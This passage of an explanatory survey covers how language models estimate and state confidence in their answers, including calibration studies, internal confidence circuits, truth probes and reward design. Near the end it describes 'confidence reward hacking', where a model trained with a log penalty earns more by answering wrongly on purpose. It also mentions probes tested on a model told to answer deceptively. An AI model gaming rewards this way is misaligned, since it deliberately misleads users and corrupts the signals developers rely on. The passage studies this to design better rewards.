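| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K maths | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On trivia, P(IK) was very well calibrated. On new tasks it kept some of its ability to rank questions but was often badly calibrated. Arithmetic shows this most clearly. The trivia-trained model separated the sums it could do from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194. Training on arithmetic cut the Brier score to 0.042.

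On story completion, the trivia-trained model gave low estimates to nearly everything and had a Brier score of 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always answering 50%. More varied training improved the results on GSM8K, but it also made a mostly underconfident model overconfident. The GSM8K Brier scores make both versions look better than they are, because the model got most of those problems wrong and could score well just by giving low estimates.

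P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model gave an estimate of 18%. The estimate rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the P(IK) training had included no articles. Incorrect hints for maths problems also raised the estimate, but less than correct ones did.

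An estimate like this might reflect how hard a question is for anyone, not what a particular model knows. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. On the 650 questions that only the first model got right, its average P(IK) was 0.463, compared with 0.409 for the second. On the 826 questions that only the second got right, the first model's average was 0.408 and the second's was 0.477. The estimates therefore partly reflect what each model knows, but differences of five to seven points are small given that one model got every one of these questions right and the other got them wrong.

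### Stated confidence in assistants

Assistants can write down how confident they are. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared such statements with the spread of the models' sampled answers. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat without training them for the task.

The researchers used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (a set of science exam questions), and all 817 from TruthfulQA. Most of the assistants did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers estimated semantic confidence from ten sampled answers per question, which another language model grouped by meaning. They call this estimate the model's conditional probability.

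The researchers then asked the model for a guess and the probability that it was right, both in the same reply. A second prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the guess with the highest probability. Each cell gives the ECE for the ten samples, for the one-guess prompt, and for the four-guess prompt.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
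| ChatGPT | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

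With one guess, the stated number was better calibrated than the sampled share in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The exceptions were Claude 1 on SciQ and TruthfulQA, and Claude 2 on SciQ. With four guesses, the stated number was better in 14 of 15, often with less than half the error. Every model had a large error on TruthfulQA, the lowest being GPT-4's 0.198.

Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology, where considering alternatives makes people less overconfident. The prompt did not consistently improve the ranking of answers by confidence, so it seems to have worked mainly by lowering the stated probabilities. To measure ranking, they computed accuracy on smaller and smaller sets of the most confident answers and averaged the results. On SciQ, this average rose from 0.744 with one guess to 0.763 with four for ChatGPT, but fell from 0.843 to 0.815 for GPT-4.

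By the same measure, sampling sometimes scored higher than stated confidence. On TriviaQA, Llama-2-70B-Chat scored 0.865 with samples and 0.793 with a stated number, and Claude 1 scored 0.915 and 0.839. The comparison somewhat favors sampling, because that method also chose the most common of ten answers, which is likely to be right more often than a single guess.

Ten samples also give only a coarse estimate of confidence. If all ten agree, the estimate is exactly 1, and no temperature can lower it. This may be why stated numbers still had lower error after Tian and colleagues fitted a temperature to each method. For GPT-4 on SciQ, the error fell from 0.219 to 0.165 for the samples and from 0.201 to 0.084 for the stated numbers. Doubling the number of samples made no meaningful difference for ChatGPT.

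The sampled confidence of the Claude models has an additional bias. The researchers used the default settings, which sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 70% of the probability. As a result, the samples agree more often than samples from the model's full distribution would.

Tian and colleagues also tried P(True) on ChatGPT, again estimating it from samples. Its errors on the three sets were 0.164, 0.312 and 0.470, larger than those of both the sampled share and the stated number. This is as expected if post-training pushes true-or-false verdicts towards certainty, but a test of one model cannot establish the cause.

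Phrases worked about as well as numbers. ChatGPT chose from a list running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and the researchers used a survey of 123 people to convert each phrase to a probability. This gave an ECE of 0.166 on SciQ. The ECE fell to 0.064 when they instead set each phrase's probability to the accuracy of the answers ChatGPT gave with that phrase on a separate set of questions. A user who read ChatGPT's "likely" in the ordinary sense would therefore have been misled.

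Small changes to the prompt also affected calibration, so a calibration figure for stated confidence applies to a particular model and prompt. When ChatGPT gave its answer first and its confidence in a second reply, the ECE rose from 0.068 to 0.131 on TriviaQA and from 0.234 to 0.340 on SciQ.

The study covers short factual answers from assistants and provides little evidence about base models or long replies. Later studies, including Terranova and colleagues' on multiple-choice questions, have reached different rankings. Tian and colleagues did show that an assistant can be overconfident in its choice of answer and still state a more accurate estimate of its chance of being right.

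### Current frontier models

Companies seldom report their models' calibration, so most of the evidence on recent models comes from outside tests. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard tests models on 2,500 very hard questions that Scale AI created with the Center for AI Safety. Models give an answer and a confidence, and the leaderboard reports the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. Squaring gives large gaps more weight than they have in ECE, so the RMS error is at least as large as the ECE for the same bins.

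The calibration error is at least as large as the gap between a model's average confidence and its overall accuracy. The last column adds the error to the accuracy, which gives an approximate upper limit on the model's average confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Ceiling on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
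| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |

When the exam first appeared in early 2025, models had calibration errors above 80 and accuracies below 10%. Higher accuracy alone could explain much of the improvement since then. A model that always states 90% is overconfident by 85 points if it gets 5% of the questions right, but by only 35 points if it gets 55% right. The leaderboard's top entry, with an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39, could be such a model.

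The second-place entry has an accuracy of 46.5%, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, but its calibration error is 20 instead of 51, so its average confidence was at most about 67%. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well they recognize that a question is too hard for them.

The exam exaggerates overconfidence, however, because its makers kept only questions that several leading models had failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 candidate questions with 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. If the makers keep only those 200, the model's accuracy on the exam is zero and its calibration error is 80 points. The effect is weaker for models that were not used to select the questions, but they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

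Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident, because some right answers are marked wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

Some models do better on other kinds of questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions in four groups: spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.1875 that a guesser would get by always stating 25%.

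Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview thus ties for first place here, yet has one of the larger errors in the table above. These results are compatible because a model can recognize from the type of question alone that it cannot know a kiosk's colour, but the exam's questions look answerable, so the model has to notice that its own attempt has failed.

Calibration was imperfect even on the unknowable questions. The better models tended to put their chance of being right at 25%, but they were right more often, presumably because some of the listed options were more plausible than others.

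*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) also ranks Claude Opus 4.6 highly. On chemistry questions, the model answered 83.8% correctly, with an average confidence of 0.838 and an ECE of 0.027. Many models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, had confidence that stayed close to the maximum, and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not match Opus 4.6's calibration either.

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence in levels up to 5. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and higher for other models. These three models differed more at level 5, where the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. That difference matters to anyone who acts only on the most confident answers.

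*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports the newest figures, from September 2026, which are less encouraging. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a confidence between 90 and 100, with an average of 98.5, but 82.9% of them were right. In a second condition, 118 of the 123 answers with a stated confidence fell in the same band, and 81.4% of those 118 were right. Confidence scores this close together barely help a user pick out the wrong answers. Claude Fable 5's scores were more spread out. The developers of both models have since released stronger ones, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

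### Whether reasoning first helps

Reasoning could make a model's stated confidence more accurate by giving the model a chance to notice its mistakes. It could also make it less accurate, because the model states its confidence just after writing an argument for its answer.

*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that these two reasoning models had significantly lower calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam than their predecessors. The models also differed from earlier ones in ways other than reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

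ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, in which they changed only the amount of reasoning that GPT-5 did. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard one, and was 0.121 at the high setting. Some reasoning helped, and more of it brought no further gain.

But the Brier score also depends on accuracy. If a model always states 90% confidence, its score improves from 0.21 to 0.13 when its accuracy rises from 75% to 85%. GPT-5's improvement may therefore come partly or wholly from getting more questions right.

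Long reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model's stated confidence will vary over a wide range. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tests three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, with ten responses to each question. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the stated confidences clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

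One can test whether reasoning improves a model's confidence estimates, apart from any effect on its answers, by keeping the answer fixed and adding reasoning only before the estimate. Tian and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT, along with prompts that asked for reasoning before the answer. None of these prompts noticeably improved calibration on any of the three question sets.

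## What a stated confidence draws on inside the model

When an assistant writes that it is 80% confident, the number could be a readout of the answer's token probabilities, so that whatever made "Canberra" a likely answer also makes the stated confidence high. Or it could come from a separate assessment, in which the network processes the finished answer and estimates how well it fits the question. The model usually writes the answer to which it gave the highest probability, so a pure readout would rarely reveal a mistake, while a separate assessment could still give that answer low confidence.

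In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these hypotheses on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, where the researchers work. The model first answered trivia questions. It then saw each question again with its own answer and, without reasoning first, rated its confidence by picking one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Its ratings were fairly informative, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

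### Tracing the number through the network

Gemma 3 27B processes text in 62 layers. At every token position, each layer updates a long list of numbers called activations, partly by drawing on earlier positions, but never later ones, through a mechanism called attention. The activations at the line break just after the answer therefore cannot depend on the request for a confidence rating, which comes later in the prompt. If these activations influence the rating, the model starts assessing the answer before the request appears in the prompt. Alternatively, the model may assess the answer only at the end of the prompt, at the colon after which it writes its rating.

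Kumaran and colleagues looked for the assessment by changing activations at one position and layer at a time. For activation steering, they computed the average activations for 25 answers with the highest stated confidence and for 25 with the lowest, then subtracted the second average from the first. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference could not simply reflect whether an answer was right. They then added or subtracted a small multiple of this difference while the model rated other answers.

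| Position | Effect of steering on stated confidence | Layers where the effect peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Last token before the answer | None | |
| Line break after the answer | Strong | 21–25 |
| The token after that line break | None | |
| Colon before the rating | Strong | 30–35 |

Steering also worked at the last token of the answer, but this result is harder to interpret because that token also carries the answer's content.

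A second technique, activation patching, tests whether one position holds enough information to restore a confidence rating. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, and the stated confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at the line break, in layer 25 only. This recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while doing the same one token later recovered none. Because the effects of the replacement remained everywhere else, a partial recovery is roughly what would be expected if the information were spread over several layers and positions.

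The activations at the line break might still represent the answer itself instead of confidence in it. To check, the researchers swapped these activations between questions. When a high-confidence answer received activations from a low-confidence one, its rating fell, and the reverse swap raised the low-confidence answer's rating. Swaps between answers with similar confidence changed the rating much less. The question and answer stayed the same throughout, so something close to a confidence level must have moved with the activations.

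Attention blocking shows that information about confidence passes from the answer's tokens to the line break, and from there to the colon, where the model writes its rating. The researchers stopped one position from attending to another and counted how many ratings changed, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon from the line break changed up to 21% of ratings, while blocking it from the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking it from an irrelevant token. Blocking the line break from the answer changed about 20%, and this effect appeared in earlier layers.

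With the original, longer prompt, cutting the link between the line break and the colon had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens between them. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe this route as the dominant one in their tests, not the only one. Most of the results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for Magistral Small, a reasoning model. But in Magistral, wiping out the activations at the line break made no difference, apparently because the reasoning before the answer held much of the same information.

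### How much the token probabilities explain

Stated confidence seems to draw on more than token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues computed six summaries of the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens: their mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

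Steering, patching and averaging out the activations at the last token before the answer, the position that produces the answer, had no effect on the model's confidence rating. In a separate regression with different settings, activations there explained about 20% of the variance in the rating, compared with about 75% at the line break. Some information about the rating is therefore present before the answer, but the model does not seem to use it when it states its confidence.

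The mean log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.29. Both contain information about correctness, but they often give low scores to different answers.

These results are strong evidence against stated confidence being a simple readout of the string's probability. They are weaker evidence against a link with semantic confidence, because all six measures describe a single wording of the answer, not its whole answer class. If stated confidence reflected the total probability of the class, it could look almost unrelated to the token probabilities. Comparing stated confidence with the share of sampled answers that fall in the class would test this.

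### A direction for accuracy and a direction for stated confidence

A separate assessment could still miss information about accuracy that exists elsewhere in the network. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that this happens, based on a study of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Their main tool is the linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. They choose the weights so that the total predicts something they have measured. For accuracy, they sampled 50 answers to each question and fitted the probe to predict the share that were right. The probe used the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. For Qwen's base model, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured shares. The probe resembles the P(IK)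 of Kadavath and colleagues, except that training it leaves the network unchanged.

The model was also asked to say, without solving the problem, how confident it was that it could solve it, and a second probe predicted the number it gave. A probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine between the accuracy probe and the stated-confidence probe was below 0.04 in every layer.

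Near-perpendicular directions for accuracy and stated confidence are weaker evidence than they may seem that the two are separate, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular directions can also carry correlated information. Height and weight, for example, are plotted on perpendicular axes, but taller people tend to be heavier. Miao and Ungar therefore compared a set of ten directions for accuracy with a set of ten for stated confidence. After they removed all ten accuracy directions, the stated-confidence probe kept 96–99% of its explained variance. The strongest correlation they found between the two sets was 0.40, which indicates limited overlap.

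The relationship also changed with the prompt. Using directions computed from the difference between high and low cases, they found a cosine of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a problem distorts the rating. But the combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they measured activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem alone may cause the change.

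Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the model's stated confidence. They used the probe to estimate the chance of success on each question, then steered the model along the stated-confidence direction at a strength chosen so that its average rating should match the estimate. On a set of maths problems, for example, a steering strength of −0.25 lowered Qwen's average rating from 66 to 49, so a question with an estimated 49% chance of success would get roughly that strength.

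This lowered the calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap in a model that forecasts events. Probes recovered a well-calibrated confidence that the model's stated probability distorted.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the problem is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". Their experiment shows that the activations contain enough information to estimate accuracy well and that the stated number is easy to move, but not that the model has an estimate it fails to report. The researchers built the estimate themselves by fitting weights to thousands of activations using marked answers, and they could have printed the probe's output without steering the model. Such a probe might rely on features that tend to go with hard questions, such as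 their topic or length, which the network never combines into a judgement of its own chances of being right.

### Circuits that inflate confidence

Overconfidence can also be traced to specific parts of a model. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts that raise a model's confidence rating after a wrong answer. They mainly studied two 3-billion-parameter assistants, from the Qwen and Llama families. Each assistant answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

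They replaced each of the model's wrong answers in the conversation with the correct one and left everything else the same. They then measured the change in the average raw score of high ratings, such as 90, minus that of low ratings, such as 10. They selected the cases in which the correct answer sharply lowered this difference and traced which connections between components were responsible.

The top 3,000 connections in the network, fewer than 0.6% of the total, were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74–79% of the original score. The most important components were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across different sets of questions.

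Steering ten components away from overconfidence cut Qwen's ECE on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.492 to 0.111. For Llama, replacing the components' output with a fixed average cut ECE from 0.570 to 0.018. But the resulting Brier score was 0.161, worse than the 0.146 from a milder intervention that left ECE at 0.063. The stronger intervention probably erased some of the difference in confidence between correct and incorrect answers. Ordinary recalibration of Llama's stated numbers did as well or better on ECE, at 0.008, so this work is mainly useful for explaining overconfidence.

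A further test on Qwen asked what the circuit responds to. One question was about Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect".

| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Average change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

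True and false replacements all lowered the score by a similar amount. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence reflects what it said rather than what is true.

A false belief could also explain these results. Someone who wrongly thinks that Feilden was an architect would doubt "politician", "priest" and "board game" alike, and the researchers had selected cases in which the model preferred its wrong answer to the right one. The evidence that assistants give an answer higher confidence when it appears under their own name than under a user's is stronger, because the claim is the same in both cases. Zhao and colleagues also found a different circuit in the cases where the correct answer raised confidence. It shared none of its top ten components with their overconfidence circuit, so the overconfidence circuit is only part of whatever produces the rating.

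### What probes for truth show

Related research uses probes to separate true statements from false ones. The researcher records activations as the model reads sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", and fits weights that predict whether each sentence is true. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the information is decodable, meaning someone with the right weights can extract it. It doesn't show what the probe has picked up or whether the model uses it.

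A probe trained to detect truth can learn a different feature that fails on negated sentences. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements about cities in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes were almost perfect from the fourth of the model's 32 layers onward. But on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they rated nearly every false sentence above the true ones. They had probably learned something like whether the city and country belong together, which matches truth only in sentences without "not". Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence.

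Other studies disagree about how far probes for truth generalize. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model transferred well among five types of truth, but failed when trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained for one task often failed on another. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that how well a probe handles negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), negation did not affect the probes but made P(True) worse at separating true statements from false ones.

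Common probes also cannot show that a model has no opinion. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), they often confidently label statements true or false when the right label is neither. This is a serious flaw in a tool for detecting beliefs, because a model may have no view on many claims.

Even a probe that detects truth may read information that has little effect on the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-9B, which they instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They broke its activations into thousands of features and ranked them once by how closely they aligned with a truth probe and once by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

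Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped 13–27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Almost all the flips were from "True" to "False", and the model did not become more accurate. The shared features thus push the model towards saying "True" rather than towards honesty.

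*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) shows that information about an error can be almost perfectly decodable inside a model without showing up in its answer or stated confidence. The researchers put a wrong intermediate result into multi-step arithmetic problems. Probes on five model setups detected the corrupted problems with an AUROC above 0.98, but the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. The models' stated confidence collapsed to two values, with similar error rates for both.

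### A belief about the answer, or something weaker

Changing the assessment that Kumaran and colleagues found after the answer changes what the model says, so that assessment is a better candidate for a belief than anything a probe merely decodes. A belief should also affect what the model does with its answer, not just the number it gives when asked.

There is evidence that the same internal state helps produce both a model's stated confidence and its decision to reject an answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct. It accepted 98% of the right answers but also 68% of the wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, token probabilities could not predict which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.48). Its earlier stated confidence could (0.74), and a probe of the model's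 activations at the line break after the answer did better (0.96). The researchers also found that these activations causally affect the model's verdict, though they only weakly predicted whether a second attempt would succeed (0.61).

Confidence also influences whether a model declines to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. Gemma abstained less when steered towards high confidence and more when steered towards low confidence. This is less surprising given that they built the steering direction from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and in abstaining. They steered at the last token before the choice. That position had no influence on stated confidence in the trivia experiment, but here abstaining was itself one of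 the answers.

In a later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) proposes a less favorable interpretation of stated confidence. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. They learned only afterwards that they could either show each answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average, but token probabilities showed no such gap.

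Stated confidence can predict a model's decision to show an answer better than it predicts correctness, even if each rating is an honest but imperfect estimate of correctness. For example, if a model shows every answer it rates above 70, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly. Kumaran therefore took four models answering without reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer.

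This changes how to interpret the earlier 38%. The activations do contain extra information, but in these multiple-choice tests, the part of stated confidence that goes beyond token probabilities barely helps predict whether the answer is right. The result may differ for open trivia questions, which Kumaran did not use, and for reasoning models, whose stated confidence sometimes predicted correctness better than token probabilities did.

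A state can track the truth weakly and still be a belief. People act on their false beliefs too, so their confidence can predict what they do better than it predicts whether they are right. It would count against belief if the state changed with the consequences of answering while the evidence stayed the same. Announcing a heavy penalty for errors before the model answered should make it less ready to commit to an answer, but shouldn't weaken its belief about Feilden's occupation. None of these experiments tested whether the state after the answer changes with the consequences.

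In the models studied so far, the network assesses the answer it has just given and uses that assessment when it rates, checks or withholds the answer. The assessment is partly separate from the probability of the words and only loosely tied to whether the answer is true. These findings don't yet establish a degree of belief about the world, which would also have to stay consistent across related claims and respond properly to evidence. Most studies of network internals used open models with 3 to 31 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models may work differently.

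## Training stated confidence towards the truth or towards the model's own answers

Developers can change a model's stated confidence by further training, but they first have to decide what it should match. Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often answers with that confidence are right, and faithful if it matches how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked again.

Suppose someone asks an assistant for the capital of Australia 100 times, and it answers "Sydney" 95 times and "Canberra" five times. A faithful assistant would say it is 95% confident in Sydney. A calibrated assistant need not say 0%, even though Sydney is wrong, because calibration is measured across many answers. If the answers that the assistant gives 95 times out of 100 are right 70% of the time, stating 70% confidence in each of them is calibrated, and stating 95% is overconfident by 25 points.

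Confidence that is faithful to the model's own answers can also be too low, as on the maths problems where a model's derivations often disagreed but the most common answer was nearly always right. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the two targets are nearly the same for base models that answer directly, so the choice between them matters most for assistants and for models that reason step by step.

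### Why a scoring rule can reward honest numbers

Let p be the chance that an answer is right and q the confidence that the model states. The expected Brier loss is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

This average penalty is lowest when the model states the true chance, q = p, as with any proper scoring rule. If p is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.27 for stating 95% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

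Squaring the difference between the model's confidence and the outcome matters. With the absolute difference, the expected loss would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or p + q(1 − 2p). This is a straight line in q, so the model would minimize its loss by stating either 0% or 100%. A model with a 70% chance of being right would do best by stating 100%.

A right-or-wrong reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p whatever confidence the model states, so training on this reward does not push the stated confidence towards p. It also encourages guessing, for the same reason that right-or-wrong benchmarks do.

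### CalibratedMath

Lin and colleagues were the first to train a language model to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They used supervised training, which required a confidence label for each of GPT-3's answers. They thought rewards from a proper scoring rule would be more principled, but supervised training was easier through OpenAI's interface.

Their test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 kinds of arithmetic task, which they subdivided by number of digits and number format. They sampled 100 questions from each subdivision and labelled every answer with GPT-3's accuracy on those questions. If GPT-3 got 19 right, all 100 answers had the label 19%. These labels are crude, since even the answer "10 × 10 = 100" would get a low one if GPT-3 failed most two-digit multiplications.

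The researchers trained GPT-3 on tasks based on addition and subtraction, where its median accuracy was 21%. They tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, where its median accuracy was 65%. They kept its answers fixed, so only the confidence could change. The table gives Brier scores.

| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
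|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| P(True), after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Length-normalized probability, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| The same number for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

GPT-3's stated confidence transferred best to questions with several right answers. It was still too low there, because GPT-3 had trained on harder questions. On multiplication and division, it did no better than giving every question the same confidence. Training on a few kinds of question thus taught GPT-3 something that carried over to other kinds, but its stated confidence was not reliable on all of them.

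Lin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 had simply learned that long numbers are hard by fitting a formula that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On the multiplication and division test set, the formula scored 0.177 and GPT-3's stated number scored 0.127 in this comparison (lower is better), so simple cues cannot explain that result. On the other test set, the scores were 0.297 and 0.290, so simple cues could explain most of the result. Fifty examples in the prompt worked almost as well as training on thousands, which suggests that GPT-3 already represented something relevant to its chances of being right.

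### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

Later researchers used the rewards that Lin and colleagues had wanted. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer and state a confidence, then subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward. With z = 1 for a right answer and z = 0 for a wrong one:

reward = z − (q − z)²

If the model states q = p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

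Both terms are needed, because under the Brier penalty alone a model could give an absurd answer, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty. Some combined rewards have the same problem. One of them replaces the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one, which adds log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. The table shows the expected reward when the model gives its best answer and honestly states its confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a reward of 0 in every column.

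| Chance that the best answer is right | Brier penalty alone | Accuracy and Brier penalty | Accuracy and log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |

With the log penalty, a model gets a higher expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. The log penalty is a proper scoring rule, but it has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded proper rule avoids the problem if the reward for right answers is large enough. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this behaviour "confidence reward hacking" and reports that it occurs on practical datasets. A model can also get the higher reward by declining to answer, if the scoring counts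 that as wrong.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of these paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | ECE | AUROC |
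|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. It would have the same ECE and AUROC if it stated 100% confidence every time. Adding the Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, it halved the base model's calibration error, but the resulting ECE of 0.21 is still large.

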